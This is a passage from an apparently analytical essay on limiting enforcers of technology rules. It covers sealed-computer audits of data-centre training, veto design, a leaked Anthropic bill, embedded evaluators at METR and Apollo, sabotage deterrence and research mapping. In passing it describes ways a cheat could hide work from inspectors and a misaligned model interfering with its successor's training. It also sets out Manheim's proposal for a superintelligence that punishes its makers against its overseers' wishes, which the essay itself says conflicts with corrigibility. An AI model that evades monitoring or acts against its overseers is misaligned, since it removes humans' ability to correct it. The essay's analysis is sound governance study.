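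Apple may do little harm because it has no police and its customers can leave. If so, an AI enforcer should separate the people who see the data from the people who can act on it.

### Checking a data centre without seeing its work

Structured transparency is easier to apply to computers than to people. Suppose a country wants to show that a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips did no forbidden training last month, without revealing its code or its customers' data. One possible procedure has five steps:

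1. The data centre records what each chip does in each hour and sends the inspectors a fingerprint of every record. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the record. It does not reveal the contents, but the operator cannot change the record later without producing a different fingerprint.
2. The operator declares what kind of work each record contains, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model.
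3. At the end of the month, the inspectors pick some records at random.
4. The operator feeds those records into a computer that both sides have examined, in a sealed room with no outside connection. The computer checks the fingerprints, repeats the work and tests whether it is what the operator declared.
5. The computer displays only "pass" or "fail", and the two sides then destroy its memory together.

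If the result is a "fail", the keyholders could decide whether to let a few named inspectors see more. If it is a "pass", nobody outside the data centre learns anything about its code or users, and the inspectorate has no archive of secrets that a corrupt director could exploit.

The inspectors would need to check only a small sample of records. A run just large enough to be banned under the draft treaty would use about 4 per cent of this data centre's monthly chip-hours. If the operator disguised it as permitted work, a random sample of 100 one-hour records would include at least one false record about 98 per cent of the time. If the data centre had 100,000 chips, inspectors would detect the run only about 32 per cent of the time with the same sample, and would need about 1,000 records to detect it 98 per cent of the time.

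This procedure has several weaknesses. It doesn't cover undeclared data centres. Chips that repeat a calculation can give slightly different answers, so the checking computer has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might hide something in them. Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the computer. Someone also has to define forbidden training precisely enough for a machine to recognize it, which is much harder when the rule bans a new research method than when it limits FLOP.

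### Narrow powers, expiry dates and vetoes

Even if privacy technology can limit what an enforcer learns, laws and institutions have to limit its actions. The simplest limit is a narrow mandate. An agency that may only stop large training runs has no authority to ask who attended a protest, and its own staff would recognize such a request as improper. The mandate is harder to keep narrow if the danger moves from large data centres to small ones and then to research.

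An expiry date means that supporters of a power must win approval for it again every few years. Congress voted on the warrant requirement in 2024 because Section 702 was about to expire, but it renewed the power without the requirement, so an expiry date guarantees critics little more than a debate. In an AI treaty, an expiry date could also do harm, because governments might quietly prepare to race as it approached.

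Someone also has to inspect the enforcer. Its computers could log every search, and a separate body with its own budget could read the logs and publish what it found. Americans learned how often the FBI had searched improperly because a court was reviewing the searches. The reviewers could be corrupt too, but then a plot to misuse the searches would have to include people from both bodies.

Requiring more people to approve an order makes abuse harder and emergency action less reliable. Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive order and a 95 per cent chance of approving a justified emergency order in time, and that the bodies decide independently:

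| Approval needed from | Abusive order succeeds | Justified emergency order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 95% |
| Both of two | 1% | 90% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 86% |
| All of five | 0.001% | 77% |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | 98% |

Every extra veto makes abuse ten times less likely, but with five vetoes almost a quarter of justified orders fail. Requiring approval from four out of five bodies reduces both abuse and failed orders compared with relying on one body, because a single slow body cannot block an urgent order and a single corrupt body cannot push through an abusive one. This advantage depends on the bodies being independent, and five bodies appointed by the same president might be no safer than one.

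Vetoes also take time. If five bodies considered an order one after another and each took two days, the decision would take ten days, while 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in a little over one day. It is faster to let one official act immediately and have the order lapse unless others confirm it, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does for emergency changes to its limits. This suits an order to switch off a data centre but not an order to bomb one, because bombing can't be undone if the official was wrong.

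### A draft law that requires a court

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, drafted a bill that combines several of these limits. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

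*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a bill under which one court in Washington would hear cases about halting AI models. The court's first order could suspend a model for 45 days. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The draft therefore has a narrow mandate, judicial approval and an expiry date.

Critics thought these limits would protect the developer more than the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

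The evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require evaluators to have licences.

The draft would also prevent other federal agencies, state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This would protect a company from many separate enforcers, some of which might act for political reasons. But if the Commerce Department were slow, incompetent or too friendly with the company, nobody else could use this power.

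Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses it. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and argues that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He points out that even under workplace safety law, which Cimino had used as a comparison, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified.

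Both sides had in mind the export controls that the Trump administration imposed earlier in 2026 on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company blocked access for all users, and the Cato Institute complained that the administration had given no public explanation. The episode is a good argument for involving judges, because a government that can stop a model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. But Cimino said the bill would leave export controls in place, so it might not prevent a repetition.

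The requirement that a risk be imminent is the draft's weakest point. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might be available for months before anyone used it that way, and a model that was escaping might leave only minutes to act. A fairer rule might let the department suspend a model for a few days on an evaluator's warning, then require a court's approval to extend the suspension. The department could still abuse this power for a few days, which would cost a company money but would be much easier to undo than an escape.

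### Evaluators inside the companies

Courts and agencies can act only on what they know, and AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions, which is a form of structured transparency that uses people instead of a sealed computer.

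Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to put evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst dangers could arise earlier, while only the company is using it. For example, a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor. Embedded evaluators could also notice if executives were using a secret model to gain power.

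METR's first reports appeared on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Public disagreement of this kind is some evidence that METR is independent.

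Readers could not check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had made cuts.

The arrangement is also voluntary. A month before it began, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that the company could revoke any authority METR had, and that some of METR's staff had close social ties to people at AI companies. The right to publish partly answers this objection, because it lets METR warn the public about a dangerous model. But METR cannot stop anyone from using the model, and it could lose its access afterwards. It cannot enforce anything, though having so little power would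 also make it a poor instrument for a would-be dictator.

OpenAI took a more restrictive approach. In November it signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who worked at the company for four months, with limited access, to find out whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised.

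Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and soon did so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that these limits might prevent the team from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders at least know to trust a reassuring result less. A company under competitive pressure can narrow evaluators' access just when their work matters most, and only a law could reliably prevent that.

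### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to reduce the need for an enforcer by making attacks less effective. He calls this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, and set it out in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but puts more weight on speeding up defences, and favours those that people can use without depending on a central authority. Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure software and better ways to check what one reads.

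This approach is mainly useful against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because a good defence works without anyone having to find or watch the attacker. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus infects three others, and each protective measure, such as filtering air or killing germs with ultraviolet light, cuts transmission by 30 per cent. Three measures would reduce the number to 3 × 0.7³, or about 1.03, and the outbreak would still grow slowly. A fourth would reduce it to about 0.72, and the outbreak would die out.

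A building owner who installs filters, however, pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the occupants would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Nielsen thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to make protective technology profitable enough for markets to supply it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax", though he admits it is difficult to charge for a harm that has not happened yet.

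Defensive technology also shifts power. Nielsen is extremely uneasy that solving technology's problems with more technology transfers power to the people who design and build it. Whoever decides what counts as defensive also gains influence, and some technologies are hard to classify. Bostrom's list of protective technologies includes better tools for detecting secret weapons programmes, which are a form of surveillance. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it first, who may be the attacker.

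The approach fails where no affordable defence exists. For example, better air filters would not stop a glass-and-battery bomb. The approach also does little about a race to superintelligence unless alignment is among the defences developed in time, because air filters do not prevent a developer from losing control of its system.

Buterin partly concedes this. In a follow-up essay in 2025 he suggested, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so the bodies could not halt everyone else's computers and keep their own running. This would be a powerful form of global governance, but it could not give its operators an exclusive lead in AI. The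 proposal assumes that chip makers can build a signature check that a determined government cannot remove.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state can also act alone to stop a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers already deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, because each could sabotage the other's attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin by spying and covertly interfering with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them.

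This addresses Type-2a vulnerabilities without needing a treaty or an agency. Power would stay divided, but unequally, because the states with the best spies, hackers and missiles would decide how far everyone else could go. Intelligence services would also become more important within those states.

The strategy assumes that a government can detect a dangerous project in time and damage it badly enough, and that its rival will accept the damage without starting a war. Nuclear deterrence had a fairly clear trigger, since everyone could recognize a nuclear attack. But AI improves in small steps, and two governments may disagree about which step is intolerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing on the ladder of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the danger, but they require some of the cooperation that the strategy was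 supposed to do without.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and every six months a rival destroys four months' worth. The project still advances by two months each time and finishes in five or six years. Its owners would learn to hide it, spread it over more sites or protect it better. A government that expected to become safe from sabotage soon would give its rival a reason to strike at once, which is the same instability as in Bostrom's safe first strike.

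Deterrence does nothing about Type-1 threats, because people with apocalyptic aims do not fear losing a data centre. It might make these threats more dangerous if a state stole a rival's model to sabotage it and then failed to keep the copy secure.

### A public promise to punish defectors

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a much stranger enforcer, the superintelligence itself. He wants governments, companies and the public to agree openly that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by doing so. The superintelligence would learn of this, probably from its training data, and could penalize the people who had broken an agreement to build it, or refuse to reward them.

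The proposal targets Type-2a races. As with treaty inspections, a penalty twice as large as the prize would deter cheating if the chance of punishment were above one in three. Inspectors might struggle to achieve even those odds against a hidden project, but a superintelligence would presumably know how its makers had built it, and so whether they had cheated.

A government would still have to believe that the system would care if the government broke the agreement. Manheim thinks a system aligned with human values would recognize treachery as wrong, and an unaligned system would be dangerous to its makers anyway, so cheating would be foolish in both cases. This argument does not cover a system that reliably obeys its owners and has no values of its own. Manheim considers such a system possible but calls it untrustworthy and self-defeating. A government racing for military dominance might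 still want one, and might remove the agreement from the training data or train the system to ignore it.

A benevolent system also might not carry out the threat. Once the system exists, punishing its makers cannot prevent the cheating that created it, so it might forgive them and work on curing diseases instead.

The proposal requires no inspectorate and could strengthen any other agreement at almost no cost. But if it worked as intended, the superintelligence would hold more power than any human enforcer and would use that power against the wishes of the people in charge of it. That conflicts with the common safety aim of building systems that let humans correct them. Manheim himself expects the proposal to shift incentives only a little and says it is not sufficient for safety.

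### Screening research before an invention exists

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that it makes more sense to identify the black balls in Bostrom's urn and leave them there than to keep drawing at random. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They could combine expert surveys, patent analyses and computer simulations, as some have already done to rank options in the aerospace industry. Funders and regulators could then steer research away from the dangerous branches.

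This would help most with Type-0 accidents and with Type-1 vulnerabilities, where prevention becomes very hard once a method is public. It would help with an AI race only if rival governments accepted the same map and acted on it. The difficulty is getting them to avoid the danger, since they already know roughly where it lies.

The method assumes that people can foresee inventions well enough to avoid them. Ćirković answers that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine, such as determining what distant stars are made of, and he leaves it to sceptics to prove that a map is impossible. Those examples show that confident pessimists are sometimes wrong, but they give little reason to expect this method to succeed.

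Nielsen gives a reason to think the most dangerous inventions may be the hardest to foresee. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd until someone understood the chemistry. Once someone did, a little oxygen and a spark might burn the whole surface. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his example suggests that mapmakers might have to discover much of the dangerous knowledge before they could mark it as forbidden.

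Nuclear weapons are a more realistic example. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The laws of physics therefore do not require such an explosion to be expensive, and there might be an easier way to produce one.

A good map would also help anyone who wanted a black ball. The weapons designer Ted Taylor once told a journalist that there was an extremely simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it. Nielsen recounts that a physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Nielsen adds that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired some founders of the leading AI companies. The mapmakers would therefore have to keep their work secret, which would make them another enforcer that outsiders could not check. As a milder measure, ordinary funding bodies could openly turn down a few plainly dangerous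 projects, though a determined researcher might find money elsewhere.

Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who might want to use a black ball. He suspects that totalitarianism radicalizes many of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, harsh surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. On Bostrom's assumptions, a police state that doubled the number of such people would raise the risk by about 5 to 10 percentage points. However, a novel is weak evidence for how many people this would affect. Ye's chief ally in the same book is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism rather than totalitarianism.
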